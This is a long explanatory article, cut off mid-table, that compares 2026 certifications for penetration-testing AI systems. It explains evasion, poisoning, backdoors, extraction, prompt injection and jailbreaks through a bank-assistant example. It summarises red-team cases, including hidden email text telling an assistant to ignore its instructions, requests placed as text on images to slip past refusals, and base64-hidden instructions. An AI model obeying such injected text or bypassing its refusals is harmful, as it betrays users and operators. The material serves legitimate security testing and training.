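# Penetration-testing certifications for AI systems: which exist, and what they need to cover

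## Penetration tests, certifications and the parts of an AI system

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a computer system. The client and testers agree a scope, then the testers attack within it and document the weaknesses they find. Testers have long been able to earn certifications in attacking websites, company networks and cloud accounts. For years there were none for systems that use machine learning, where a program learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote.

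As of October 2026, certifications for testing AI systems include OffSec's OSAI, Hack The Box's COAE and EC-Council's COASP, whose exams differ widely in what candidates must do. Most of the certifications are less than a year old, and they cover the field unevenly. Judging their coverage requires some understanding of what a penetration test involves and what an AI system contains.

### What a penetration tester does

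NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, set out the usual procedure in its *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008). It divides a test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting; the more familiar names are scope, reconnaissance, exploitation and report. (NIST adds that there are other acceptable ways to cut it up.)

In planning, before any testing starts, the two sides agree on the rules and goals, and management approves the test in writing. Discovery begins with finding out which machines respond, which services they run and in which versions, and sometimes who works there. The testers then compare their findings with databases of known vulnerabilities and with their own experience. In the attack phase, they try to exploit each suspected weakness, and a successful exploit confirms that the weakness is real. Often it yields only a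 foothold, so the testers return to discovery from their new position. According to NIST, most penetration tests involve looking for combinations of vulnerabilities that together give more access than any single one would. Reporting happens alongside the other phases and produces the written rules of engagement, the testers' logs and a final document that describes the weaknesses, rates the risk and recommends repairs.

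People often confuse penetration tests with vulnerability scans. A scan only checks for known weaknesses. A penetration test also exploits them to see how far an attacker could get and which business process or data would be harmed, according to guidance from the Center for Internet Security (CIS). This makes a penetration test slower and more expensive than a scan, and riskier because the attacks can crash systems.

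Red teaming starts from an adversary's goal. NIST's glossary defines a *red team exercise* as a simulated attempt, under realistic conditions, to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes in order to assess its security capabilities as a whole. A penetration tester might give a bank a list of weaknesses in its payment servers, while a red team would try to move money out and see whether anybody noticed. The two overlap, though. NIST's 2008 guide already includes the defenders' ability to detect an attack among the things a penetration test can measure.

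"Red teaming" has a wider meaning when applied to AI. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems (AI 100-2), defines AI red teaming as structured testing for flaws that include undesirable behaviour and the risks of misuse. By that definition, someone who gets a chatbot to write abuse has found something worth reporting, even if no account, data or money was in danger. So a credential with "red team" in its name might examine security testing, testing for harmful outputs, or both.

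### Certification, certificate and accreditation

A certification shows that a person has passed an assessment, while a certificate of completion shows only that they attended a course. The two can look much alike on a CV.

Accreditation goes to a firm, after an independent body has assessed it. The UK has a long-running scheme that keeps firm and person apart. NCSC's *CHECK penetration testing* describes how companies that the National Cyber Security Centre has assured may test the systems of government departments, other public bodies and critical national infrastructure. NCSC's *CHECK Scheme Standard* then defines the company, which belongs to the scheme, separately from the "CHECK Team Member", an employee whom the NCSC has approved for the work. (NCSC's own word for the companies is "assured", so the vocabulary varies even among official bodies.)

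CREST, an international body for security-testing firms, now accredits firms for AI testing. That accreditation is evidence about how a firm works, but it is much weaker evidence that the particular tester assigned to a job has ever attacked a language model. To judge the tester's experience, a client would want to see their own certification or past work.

### A bank's assistant, part by part

Suppose a bank offers its customers a chat assistant. In one message, a customer asks what a transfer abroad costs and asks the assistant to send £40 to her sister.

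Before passing any of this to the language model, the bank's software adds a *system prompt* at the start, with standing instructions about tone, permitted topics and what the assistant must never disclose. Vassilev and colleagues also use a financial assistant as an example, with a system prompt that tells it to be helpful and concise. Next, the software looks for relevant documents. The bank has split its fee tables and help pages into passages and stored each one with an *embedding*, a list of numbers that roughly represents what the passage is about. The software computes an embedding for the customer's question too, fetches the passages with the closest embeddings, and adds them to the text. This design is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

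The language model now reads the system prompt, the passages and the customer's message as one long text and writes a continuation. The continuation depends on the model's *weights*, a large set of numbers adjusted during training, and the weights depend on the *training data*. The bank rents the model from a supplier, so it has neither the weights nor the training data.

The model by itself can only write text, so for the £40 it writes a request in a fixed format. A *tool*, which is ordinary software with access to the payment system, carries out the request. A language model that can call tools and act over several steps is an *agent*.

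Before the money leaves, a separate fraud classifier scores the payment. This is a much smaller model with its own weights, which the bank trained on its past transactions, each labeled fraudulent or genuine. Its inputs are details such as the amount, the hour and whether the customer has paid this person before, with no prose. If the score passes a threshold, the bank holds the payment. Both models run on the *serving infrastructure*: the servers, storage, access keys and programming interfaces (APIs).

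A tester who can attack only chatbots would leave half of this bank's AI untested. Vassilev and colleagues divide AI into predictive systems, like the bank's classifier, and generative ones, like its assistant. In March 2025 they noted that predictive systems still made up the majority of industrial applications. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which the UK government commissioned, includes both a chatbot on a supplier's model and a fraud detector among its four standard scenarios.

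### Three things under one name

Sellers use "AI security certification" for three different skills, and the bank could have a use for each of them.

- Testing AI systems. The candidate attacks something like the assistant or the fraud classifier, and tries to make it pay the wrong person, leak a customer's data or wave through a theft.
- Testing ordinary systems with AI tools. The candidate uses a language model to scan the bank's website faster or to write exploit code. The website may contain no AI whatsoever.
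- Defending or governing AI. The candidate learns to monitor the assistant, restrict what it can reach, assess its risks, or decide who must approve a new model before customers meet it.

Strictly speaking, a penetration-testing certification for AI is a credential in attacking AI systems. Course titles are a poor guide to whether a certification qualifies, and the quickest check is probably what the candidate has to break into during the exam. If the target is a Windows network, "AI" in the title refers to the tools the candidate uses. An exam with no target may still be good, but it doesn't measure whether the candidate can carry out a penetration test.

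### The classes of attack

NIST's 2008 guide sorts the vulnerabilities that penetration testers usually exploit into eight categories, including misconfigured settings, buffer overflows and wrong file permissions. All eight are mistakes in code or configuration. The attacks in *Adversarial Machine Learning* instead exploit the fact that a model's behaviour is statistical and comes from data, so they can succeed even when all of a system's code works as its programmers intended.

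Vassilev and colleagues classify such an attack by the type of system, the stage of the model's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. As in ordinary security, an attacker may want to stop the system from working (availability), force a wrong output from it (integrity) or get restricted information out of it (privacy). Generative systems add a fourth goal, misuse, where the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on the system's outputs. Five classes of attack come up often.

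**Evasion** happens after training. The attacker leaves the model unchanged and alters the input until the model errs. For example, a thief may stay below the fraud threshold by splitting one large transfer into several and sending them when the victim normally pays bills. An input altered this way is an *adversarial example*.

**Poisoning**, strictly defined, happens during training. The attacker controls some of the training data or the model's parameters, and the damage appears later. If criminals get enough of their payments into the bank's records with the label "genuine", the next version of the classifier will learn to let such payments through. A *backdoor* is a poisoned model's hidden response to a particular trigger; without the trigger, the model behaves normally. The term "poisoning" is also used for planting documents in a retrieval store. Vassilev and colleagues call this "knowledge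 base poisoning" but discuss it under prompt injection, because it doesn't alter the training.

**Model extraction** means learning a model's parameters, architecture or behaviour by sending it queries and studying the answers. Attackers often use it to prepare another attack. With a reasonably accurate copy of the bank's fraud classifier, for example, they can practise evading detection without triggering the bank's alarms.

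**Membership inference** means working out whether a particular record was in the training data. If the training set consists of confirmed fraud cases, learning that a named customer's record is in it reveals that the customer is linked to a confirmed fraud case.

**Prompt injection** exploits the way an application joins untrusted text to trusted instructions. It is direct when the user types the hostile text, and indirect when a third party hides it in something the model will read, such as an invoice a customer uploads. The attack is possible because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare it to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a website runs a visitor's input as a database command. A *jailbreak* is a direct attack meant to get around restrictions on what the model may produce.

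How hard each of these attacks is depends on what the attacker knows. In a *white-box* test, the tester has full knowledge of the system, including its weights. In a *black-box* test, the tester can only send inputs and read outputs, and *grey-box* covers the range between. White-box testing shows how a system fares in the worst case, while black-box testing is closer to the position of most outsiders. One engagement can include both. For example, the bank can give the tester full access to its fraud classifier, including the weights, but it has no such access to the language model it rents.

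Attackers can also combine these classes, as they can ordinary vulnerabilities. An attacker could send an invoice containing instructions for the assistant to make a payment (indirect prompt injection), choosing an amount and an hour that the fraud classifier tends to pass (evasion). The payment tool could then accept the request without requiring the customer's confirmation. This last step involves no attack on a model, and the remedy is to design the tool better. Sotiropoulos uses the term *excessive agency* for a system that can take actions beyond its intended scope. A tester needs some skill with language models and classifiers, and a fair amount of skill in application security, to find this chain.

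### Where the names come from

Three families of reference work supply most of this vocabulary, and syllabuses tend to lean on them.

NIST's taxonomy is the one to use for definitions. It has a glossary and gives each attack an identifier, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion. Copying the identifiers into a syllabus requires care, because NIST's catalogue entry for Vassilev and colleagues has carried a notice since June 2025 of an error on page x, where the index of attacks begins, and the body text contains at least two identifiers (016 and 017) that the index lacks. The taxonomy's scope is a larger limitation. By design, it leaves attacks on the platform beneath a model to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies, so a course that followed it alone would skip the bank's servers, storage and access keys.

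MITRE ATLAS, from the US non-profit MITRE Corporation, is a catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. It is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue for conventional intrusions. It is more useful than a glossary for planning a test or for describing in a report how one step of an attack led to the next.

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes short lists of leading risks that developers are likely to recognise. Sotiropoulos cites two, one for applications of large language models and one for machine learning more generally, and refers readers who want complete taxonomies to ATLAS, NIST and a longer OWASP work, the AI Exchange. A course that claims to cover "the OWASP Top 10" for AI could mean either list. If it means the one for language models, it covers the bank's assistant but probably not its fraud classifier.

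## What web, network and cloud certifications cover, and where they stop

A penetration tester assigned to the bank's assistant will probably hold one of a few established certifications. Four organisations issue the best-known ones: OffSec, a training company; CompTIA, which certifies IT staff at many levels; CREST, which examines testers and accredits firms; and GIAC, which certifies security specialists. Their exams range from a two-hour question paper to a day-long practical test in which candidates break into computer systems.

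OffSec's *PEN-200 Penetration Testing with Kali Linux* (2026) is the syllabus of the course behind the OSCP+ certification. Most of its 19 topics cover breaking into Windows and Linux machines and moving from them to others in the same network. Exam candidates have 23 hours and 45 minutes to break into six machines. Three of these form a small company network that uses Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions. Candidates prove each break-in by retrieving a secret file, and then have another 24 hours to submit a report.

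CREST's (2023) syllabus for its Registered Penetration Tester exam (CRT) has similar content, in eight appendices from core skills to databases. The exam is much shorter, at two and a half hours in a test centre. In a typical sample question, the candidate has to get past a login page and copy out the "trophy" value behind it. The UK's CHECK scheme recognises the CRT. CREST (2024) also has a higher Certified Tester level (CCT), with separate exams for applications and infrastructure.

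GIAC splits the field by target, with one exam each for networks (GPEN), web applications (GWAPT) and cloud accounts (GCPN).

| Credential | What it examines | How |
|---|---|---|
| OffSec OSCP+ | Windows and Linux machines, Active Directory, web applications | Six machines to break into in 23 h 45 min, then a written report; pass mark 70 of 100 points |
| CompTIA PenTest+ (PT0-003) | Every phase of a test, across networks, web, cloud, wireless and some specialised systems | Up to 90 questions in 165 minutes, multiple-choice and performance-based |
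| CREST CRT | Networks, Windows, Linux, web applications, databases | 2.5-hour practical; 100 marks for infrastructure and 60 for web, with at least 60% needed in each |
| CREST CCT | Applications or infrastructure, at a higher level than CRT | Multiple-choice paper plus a practical, in the 2023 web syllabus |
| GIAC GPEN | Scanning, exploitation, passwords, Active Directory, some Azure | 82 questions in 3 hours, with hands-on lab tasks; pass mark 73% |
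| GIAC GWAPT | Web logins, sessions, configuration, injection attacks | 82 questions in 3 hours, with hands-on lab tasks; pass mark 71% |
| GIAC GCPN | Amazon and Microsoft cloud services, containers, software build pipelines | 75 questions in 2 hours; pass mark 70% |

None of OffSec's 19 topics, the eight CRT appendices or GIAC's 36 exam objectives is about attacking an AI model. OffSec also bans AI chatbots during the OSCP+ exam, so the exam doesn't measure skill with AI tools either.

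Cloud coverage is also patchy, which matters for anyone testing an AI system that runs on rented servers. Of the seven credentials, only the GCPN is mainly about the cloud. The introduction to OffSec's syllabus mentions "basic cloud environments", but no topic has cloud in its title. The CRT has no cloud appendix, though it still covers finger and the Berkeley r-services, decades-old protocols for looking up users and logging in remotely.

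### PenTest+, objective by objective

PenTest+ is the one conventional exam here that does mention attacks on AI, and CompTIA publishes its objectives in enough detail to measure how much. CompTIA's *PenTest+* page gives the launch date of the current version as 17 December 2024 and estimates that it will retire in 2027. The exam has five domains:

- Engagement management, 13%
- Reconnaissance and enumeration, 21%
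- Vulnerability discovery and analysis, 17%
- Attacks and exploits, 35%
- Post-exploitation and lateral movement, 14%

CompTIA (2023) divides these domains into 26 objectives (5, 4, 3, 10 and 4), none of which is wholly about AI. Objective 4.9, "Explain common attacks against specialized systems", has two bullet points on attacks on AI, prompt injection and model manipulation. It also covers attacks on phones, industrial control systems, Bluetooth and contactless cards. It lists tools for jobs such as capturing network traffic and taking apart mobile apps, but none for attacking a model. The only other mention of AI is in objective 1.4, as something to consider when writing a report. CompTIA doesn't elaborate, so this could mean the client's AI system or the tester's use of AI to write the report.

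A candidate might see one question on AI, or none. CompTIA doesn't publish weights below the domain level, but if it spread the 35% for attacks evenly over ten objectives, objective 4.9 would get about three questions out of 90, and those three would have to cover everything else in the objective as well as AI.

Eighteen of the 26 PenTest+ objectives begin "Given a scenario", which is how CompTIA asks candidates to apply a skill. Nine of the ten objectives in the attacks domain begin this way, and the exception is 4.9, which includes attacks on AI. CompTIA's web page makes the same distinction. It says candidates learn about web attacks by "performing SQL injection", but for AI it lists "explaining prompt injection and model manipulation". Someone could therefore pass PenTest+ by knowing what prompt injection is, without ever having carried it out.

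Employers shouldn't take the mention of "AI attacks" in the PenTest+ summary as evidence that the holder can attack an AI system. CompTIA does say its lists of examples aren't exhaustive, and a general exam can't cover every topic in depth. CompTIA also has a separate AI credential, SecAI+.

### What carries over to the bank's assistant

Many conventional testing skills apply to the bank's system, starting with access control. Suppose a customer asks the assistant for her last ten payments, and a tool fetches them by account number. If the tool accepts any number the model writes, anyone who gets the model to write a different number can read a stranger's payments. Web testers call this an insecure direct object reference, and CompTIA includes it among its web attacks. A web tester would check for it by sending requests to the tool without going through the model.

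The same tester would list the bank's exposed interfaces and check which ones accept requests without a login. The payment tool, the fraud classifier and the supplier's language model all have APIs, and the bank uses a secret key to access the language model. Testers already search code repositories for such keys. An outsider who stole one could run up charges on the bank's account.

Cloud permissions may matter even more. The bank keeps the fraud classifier's labelled training data in cloud storage. If too many accounts can write to that storage, an attacker can relabel some thefts as genuine and wait for the next retraining. This poisoning attack requires almost no knowledge of machine learning. GIAC expects GCPN candidates to find exposed cloud services, databases and secrets, so a holder should notice the bad permission. But they might not realise that it lets an attacker change what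 the classifier learns to count as fraud, and the severity rating in the report depends on recognising this.

Container escape also applies to AI systems. A container is an isolated package in which a program runs with its own files. If the bank lets the assistant write and run small programs, say to chart a customer's spending, the bank will probably run them in a container. Escaping from the container to the server underneath is a conventional cloud attack on CompTIA's list, and it works the same way whether a person or a model wrote the program.

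Clients need a clear report from an AI test as much as from any other penetration test. OffSec gives documentation a weight of 33% in the OSCP+, more than any other domain.

These syllabuses don't cover attacks on the models themselves. A tester who knew only this material would have no method for hiding a working instruction in an invoice, finding payments that the fraud classifier wrongly passes, copying the classifier through its API, or working out whose records were used to train it.

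### Assumptions that fail

Some conventional testing habits also go wrong on AI systems because they rely on assumptions so safe for ordinary software that nobody needs to state them.

One is that a system can keep instructions and data apart. A website open to SQL injection fails to do this because its code pastes whatever a visitor types into a database command. The standard fix is a *parameterised query*, in which the code sends the command with a placeholder for, say, a payee's name, and sends the name separately. The database then treats the name only as data, whatever it contains. CompTIA lists this among the fixes a PenTest+ candidate should know how to recommend.

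The assistant has no such gap, since everything reaches the model as one text. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft's AI red team, gives the example of an assistant that summarises a user's email. A scammer sends a message with hidden text instructing the assistant to ignore its previous instructions and output a malicious link. The bank can mark where an invoice begins and ends, or filter out suspicious phrases, and this probably helps. But these measures don't prevent injection the way a parameterised query does, so a tester who recommends only "sanitise the input" gives the bank false assurance.

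Conventional testers also expect a finding to reproduce every time. OffSec requires a report detailed enough for a competent reader to repeat each attack step by step, and it advises candidates with time to spare to reset the machines and run their attacks again. This makes sense for a Windows server, which behaves the same way after a reset. But a language model usually picks each word partly at random, so the same invoice might produce a payment on one attempt and a refusal on the next, even if nothing else has changed.

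This can mislead people in both directions. A tester who tries an attack once and fails may clear a system that is vulnerable one time in ten. If the attack does work, the bank's developers may try it once themselves, see nothing happen and close the ticket. A useful report would therefore give a rate, such as 6 payments in 40 attempts, and choosing the number of attempts takes some statistics, which conventional syllabuses have had little reason to teach. (The fraud classifier is better behaved here. The same payment normally gets the same score until the bank retrains the model.)

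Testers also expect a flaw to have a patch. When they find an outdated web server, the vendor has often published an update they can recommend installing. CompTIA's objectives include patch management and two tools used with it: CVE, a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and CVSS, a scoring system for their severity.

Suppose instead that the tester finds that the fraud classifier passes nearly any payment of £180 sent at nine on a weekday morning. There may be no faulty line of code to correct. The bank can retrain the classifier with examples of such thefts, but this also changes how it scores other payments, and could open a gap elsewhere or block honest customers. The bank would therefore have to retest the whole model, not just the reported case. For the assistant, the bank depends on the supplier for most changes to the model. On its own, it can limit the damage, for example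 by having customers confirm every new payee in the bank's app. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that a single weakness may need more than one mitigation. The tester's recommendation is therefore more like a list of partial measures, with an estimate of the remaining risk, than an instruction such as "install version 2.4".

Only the models have these problems. Testers can still reproduce a missing login check on the payment tool every time, and the bank can fix it permanently.

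### What practitioners knew

Few people in industry knew about AI security even when it was already a busy academic field, which helps explain why these syllabuses leave it out. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security at each of 28 organisations, 18 of which had more than 1,000 employees. In some smaller organisations, one person held both roles.

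Only five of the 28 organisations said they had working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. In the paper's detailed findings, 22 of the 25 that gave a usable answer said they lacked the right tools to secure their models. (The introduction gives 25 of 28, possibly because it counts the three that gave no usable answer as lacking tools.) All 28 said the security of their AI mattered to the business, but only six were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst, who worried mainly about targeted phishing and malware, said attacks on models looked "futuristic".

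Many security analysts wrongly expected the algorithms in machine-learning toolkits such as TensorFlow and PyTorch to be secure against manipulation already, because large companies had released them. Others left the problem to whoever supplied the model. A bank that rents its AI assistant in 2026 could easily make the same mistake.

Kumar and colleagues also listed what ordinary software security had and machine learning lacked, including a shared catalogue of attacks, a way to track and score vulnerabilities, red teaming, and methods for patching a model after an attack. MITRE ATLAS now provides the catalogue. Patching is still hard, for the reasons above.

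Later evidence supports this. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) reports that Boenisch and colleagues studied 72 participants in 2021 and concluded that machine-learning practitioners had low awareness of security and privacy threats because functionality took priority.

These studies help explain why training was slow to appear, but they are weaker evidence about the people who would take it. Both cover people who build or defend models, and neither measured how well a certified penetration tester would do against a model. The 28 organisations were mostly American or European, leaned towards security-conscious industries and included no startups. Both studies also predate ChatGPT. When Kumar and colleagues asked which attack would hurt most, data poisoning came top with ten votes, and prompt injection wasn't an option. Awareness has surely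 risen since then, though it's hard to say by how much.

### The case that AI is mostly ordinary software

The gap in the syllabuses may matter less than it seems, because an AI system is mostly ordinary software. The bank's assistant is one rented model surrounded by a web application, a document store, several APIs and a cloud account. A competent OSCP+ or GCPN holder might well find the worst problem in it without considering the model.

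Microsoft's AI red team grew out of the company's existing red teams in 2018. By October 2024, it had carried out over 80 operations covering more than 100 generative AI products. Some of these were models on their own, and others were applications built around a model.

Much of what Bullwinkel and colleagues report supports the reply. Academic attacks on models often use *gradients*, meaning that the attacker calculates how each small change to the input would shift the output and follows the changes that help. This takes a lot of computing and typically requires full access to the model, which most commercial systems don't provide. The red team found that basic techniques often work just as well, and sometimes better. The most effective attacks, they found, often combine several tactics against several weaknesses in the surrounding system. They warn that testers who ignore the input filters,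 databases and cloud resources around a model will likely miss important vulnerabilities, which suggests that a specialist who knows only models is poorly prepared for the bank.

A simple attack can still be unconventional, however. In one of the team's cases, a model that accepted both images and text usually refused written requests for help with illegal activities, but often complied when the testers placed the same kind of request as text on top of an image. Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of 100 web pages that may have been altered to get past a phishing detector. The attackers used tricks such as cropping, masking and stretching a company's logo. Neither attack requires calculus, but nothing in OffSec's 19 topics would lead a tester to try either one.

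Another of the team's operations combined the two kinds of skill. The testers first used prompt injections, written in a language rare in training data, to find out which internal Python functions an application had. They then used an indirect prompt injection to make the application generate a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract users' private data. A conventional tester would recognise the last step, since much of PEN-200 prepares people to run unauthorised code to steal data. But the testers needed the prompt injections to obtain the script.

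Some knowledge of models also saves time. Larger models can often read text in encodings such as base64, which writes data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols, so an attacker can sometimes use it to hide instructions. A smaller model may not understand the encoding, and testing it this way would probably waste the client's money. In Microsoft's tests of its Phi-3 models, the larger ones were generally better at following instructions. This makes a model more useful, but Bullwinkel and colleagues think it may also make it easier to jailbreak. A tester trained only on servers would have little reason to suspect either effect.

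This evidence is limited because the lessons are one team's account of its own work at one company, not a controlled comparison. Kumar co-wrote both Microsoft papers, so they aren't fully independent. A better test would give the same AI application to a group of OSCP+ holders and a group with AI training, then compare what each group found and missed.

The reply seems about half right for now. A tester with conventional skills would probably find much of what is wrong with a system like the bank's, and one without them would be a poor choice. But conventional tests don't show whether a hostile invoice can trigger a payment, and a clean report from a tester who never tried one is no evidence that it can't.

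## Certifications for testing AI systems in 2026

Organisations can now look for testers who have passed an exam in attacking AI systems. Three established training companies launched certification programmes in spring 2026. EC-Council opened its programme for the COASP (Certified Offensive AI Security Professional) on 15 March, OffSec released its course for the OSAI (OffSec AI Red Teamer) on 31 March, and Hack The Box launched the COAE (Certified Offensive AI Expert) on 2 April. Several other companies sell their own certifications, and GIAC has one on presale.

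The certifications have very similar names, but their exams differ. OSAI candidates have a day to break into a simulated company network, while The SecOps Group's exam gives candidates four hours to extract secret keys from eight language models. COASP candidates mostly answer multiple-choice questions.

### Breaking into a company: OSAI and COAE

The OSAI exam is remotely proctored and lasts 24 hours, after which candidates have another 24 hours to submit a report. According to OffSec's exam guide, the simulated company has ten machines. Six of them form two *attack chains* of three, in which each break-in opens the way to the next machine. Both chains lead to the same domain controller, the server that manages accounts for the whole network. Candidates can also reach a standalone target inside the network from either chain. The last two machines have no deliberate weaknesses and are there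 for realism.

OffSec awards 15 points for each chain machine with an AI attack route, 10 for each traditional one, 15 for the standalone AI machine and 5 for the domain controller. The total is 100 and the pass mark is 75. OffSec doesn't say how many of the six chain machines are AI machines, but only one number fits. Call it *a*:

15*a* + 10(6 − *a*) + 15 + 5 = 100

This gives *a* = 4. The exam therefore has five AI targets worth 75 points and two traditional ones worth 20, plus the domain controller. OffSec has not published this split, which is inferred from the totals.

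A candidate needs to break into at least four AI targets to pass. Three are worth 45 points, and the two traditional machines and the domain controller add 20 and 5, for a failing total of 70. Four are worth 60 points, so the candidate also needs both traditional machines, or one of them and the domain controller. One chain isn't enough, since three AI machines, the standalone target and the domain controller add up to only 65 points.

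The five AI targets are worth exactly 75 points in total, so in theory a candidate could pass without scoring on anything else. That's probably rare, because the candidate may well have to get through a traditional machine to reach the next AI one. OffSec can also deduct points for an incomplete report, and a candidate with exactly 75 would fail after any deduction.

The scoring is better evidence of AI skill than a course title, but OffSec doesn't say what makes a machine an "AI" target. Its course covers model servers and containers as AI topics, so a good OSCP+ holder might already know how to break into some of these machines without manipulating a model.

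OffSec bans AI chatbots from the OSCP+ exam but strongly encourages OSAI candidates to use AI at every stage, from reconnaissance to moving between machines. The OSAI exam is open-book, with no restrictions on tools, and OffSec considers effective use of AI a core part of the assessment. OffSec warns that candidates who don't use AI will probably find the exam extremely challenging.

Letting OSAI candidates use AI tools in the exam makes sense as preparation for the job, since working testers use them too. But while a proctor can confirm who took the exam, an employer can't tell how much of the work a model did. Models also keep improving, so unless OffSec makes the exam harder, somebody who passes in 2028 may need to know less than somebody who passed in 2026. Some clients will also impose different conditions. A bank, for example, may forbid testers to paste details of its systems into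 an outside company's chatbot, so an OSAI holder would have to work without the help that OffSec recommends.

COAE candidates have seven days for the exam. Hack The Box's *Be the human element in AI hacking with HTB COAE* (2026) describes a full assessment of the AI systems in a simulated corporate environment. Candidates must also write a "commercial-grade technical report", according to Hack The Box's *Introducing the new HTB Certified Offensive AI Expert (HTB COAE)*. Neither announcement breaks down the points, so the calculation above can't be repeated for COAE.

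The best guide to COAE's content is the 12-module preparatory path that Hack The Box developed with Google. Diablo's *Academy Certifications* sets out Hack The Box's general exam rules, which require candidates to complete 100% of the relevant path before starting the exam. These rules predate COAE, but if they apply to it, every holder has worked through all 12 modules. The syllabus is then evidence of what holders have practised, including anything the exam didn't test.

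In *Retex*, Belt, a penetration tester, describes earning the COAE. Belt's existing habits carried over well, including mapping a system, looking for misplaced trust, chaining small findings and writing them up. Belt's experience didn't carry over to the mathematics of fooling classifiers, and Belt had to look for explanations outside the course. Belt found the module on attacking data and two of the evasion modules hardest.

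ch3ngo's *AI Red Teamer by HackTheBox review*, which covers the path but not the exam, describes similar trouble. ch3ngo gave the most mathematical evasion module two stars out of five. For another, ch3ngo relied heavily on a language model, both to explain the material and to help write the code for the final assessment. Completing the path therefore shows that somebody has met these attacks and got them to work, but not necessarily that they could do it unaided. Belt also notes that the COAE exam has no proctor.

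### Attacking one application or a set of chatbots

TCM Security's *Practical AI Pentest Associate* (PAPA) is the cheapest exam with a published dollar price. It is listed at $249, including more than ten hours of training and a free retake. Candidates have two days to attack a single application built around an agent, and two more to write a professional report. There are no secret files to capture, so candidates must decide what counts as a finding. A tester working on the bank's assistant must do the same, which makes the exam a fairly close match for that engagement.

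TCM Security describes PAPA as an introduction and requires only beginner IT knowledge. It allows AI tools, as OffSec does, but instead of using a proctor, it monitors network traffic and uses other methods to detect cheating.

The SecOps Group's C-AI/MLPen (Certified AI/ML Pentester) is narrower. m8sec's *Certified AI/ML Pentester Review* describes a four-hour exam with eight language models, each protecting a secret key. The pass mark is 60%, and candidates write no report. The issuer provides a syllabus with links instead of a course. m8sec studied indirect prompt injection and poisoned retrieval stores to prepare, so the preparation is broader than the exam's format suggests.

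Getting a key out of a chatbot is a real skill that also helps a tester find out what a system prompt contains, but it doesn't show whether the bank's assistant would send money or read another customer's records. Another holder's review, 1337's *Certified AI/ML Pentester*, recommends the exam and its preparation to a penetration tester with a language-model job coming up, though not at full price. It also notes that candidates don't need Burp, the standard tool for intercepting web traffic, although testing the bank's assistant thoroughly would involve a lot of web traffic.

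TryHackMe, another online training company, has an exam called AI1. Candidates have 48 hours for 13 scenarios, all of them in a web browser, and most should need six to eight, according to BigFawn, in *AI1 Exam Guide*. One of the four sections is about inspecting model files for tampering, which few beginners' exams include. TryHackMe grades the technical tasks automatically and the written answers with the help of AI. (In an exam on prompt injection, that grader presumably needs some protection from the candidates.)

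Learn Prompting, which organised the prompt-injection competition HackAPrompt, offers exams at two levels in attacking and securing language models. Its *AI Red Teaming* introduces the associate level, AIRTA+, which is valid for two years. The professional level, AIRTP+, is for experienced practitioners and is valid for one year. Learn Prompting's descriptions of both exams mention salaries and the job market but omit the length, the pass mark and what candidates have to do, so an employer would have to ask for those details to judge either credential. Learn Prompting gives no figures to support its claim that an AIRTA+ badge puts its holder in the top 1% of experts.

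### Mostly questions: COASP

EC-Council's *Certified Offensive AI Security Professional* (COASP) has the widest syllabus of the group. Its ten modules range from reconnaissance to incident response and include prompt injection, poisoning and attacks on agents. The exam lasts six hours under live supervision and has 65 multiple-choice questions and 5 practical challenges.

If all 70 items counted equally, the five practical challenges would make up 7% of the marks, and a candidate could fail all five and still score 93%. EC-Council may well give them more weight. An employer who needs a tester, not just somebody who knows the subject, should ask about the weighting before relying on the credential.

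The syllabus is so broad that some topics get little time. EC-Council's listed durations for the ten modules add up to 545 minutes, or about nine hours, and evasion, privacy attacks and model extraction share one 45-minute module. Candidates can practise for much longer in the 30 lab exercises, which they can access for six months and which include evasion attacks on image and audio models.

EC-Council invites people on its certification page to apply for the beta exam, a trial that helps it judge how hard the questions are. The pass mark ranges from 60% to 85%, depending on the candidate's set of questions. This is a reasonable way to make sets of unequal difficulty comparable, but it means employers can learn little from a raw score. Candidates need either two years' experience in information security or official training.

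EC-Council also calls COASP the only credential built for offensive AI security work, which is plainly wrong.

### GIAC's exam, and a name with several owners

SANS is a training company whose courses lead to GIAC's exams. In May 2026 it offered SEC536, its course on attacking AI systems, as a two-day alpha version with no certification. The course now lasts three days, and SANS's *SEC536* lists the GIAC AI Penetration Tester (GAIPT) as its certification. People can buy the exam only with a course until general sale begins on 9 February 2027.

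GIAC promises practical tasks in realistic labs, covering prompt injection, retrieval, agents and the servers that connect models to tools. But under each of its seven published objectives, the candidate only has to "understand" something or "be familiar with" it, not carry out an attack. PenTest+ has the same limitation in its one objective on AI. GIAC says it will test its objectives in a lab, however, so its exam may require more than their wording suggests.

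More than one seller uses the name "CAIPT", so anyone who sees it on a CV needs to ask which provider issued it. Redfox Cybersecurity Academy uses it for an eight-hour course with hands-on labs. Tonex's *Certified AI Penetration Tester* is a two-day course for a credential called CAIPT-RT, where RT stands for "Red Team". Hackers Academy offers a third course, also called *Certified AI Penetration Tester*, at the Black Hat MEA security conference for $1,400. Its topics include model evasion and poisoning.

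CISA, the US national cybersecurity agency, also lists Tonex's course in its training catalogue as *Certified AI Penetration Tester*. The listing makes the course easier to find, but it isn't an assessment of the exam. Anyone who sees CAIPT on a CV should ask who issued it and what the holder had to do to earn it.

### The exams side by side

A dash marks a detail missing from the issuer's description or, for C-AI/MLPen, from the holders' reviews.

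| Credential and issuer | Date | Format and length | Price | Prerequisites | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSAI / OSAI+, OffSec | Course 31 March 2026; first exam date 15 July 2026 | Practical, proctored; 24 h plus 24 h for the report | From $1,749 with the course | Security fundamentals, some familiarity with AI | OSAI never; OSAI+ after 3 years |
| COAE, Hack The Box | 2 April 2026 | Practical, unproctored; 7 days, report included | Part of the Silver Annual subscription | The full 12-module path, under general exam rules | – |
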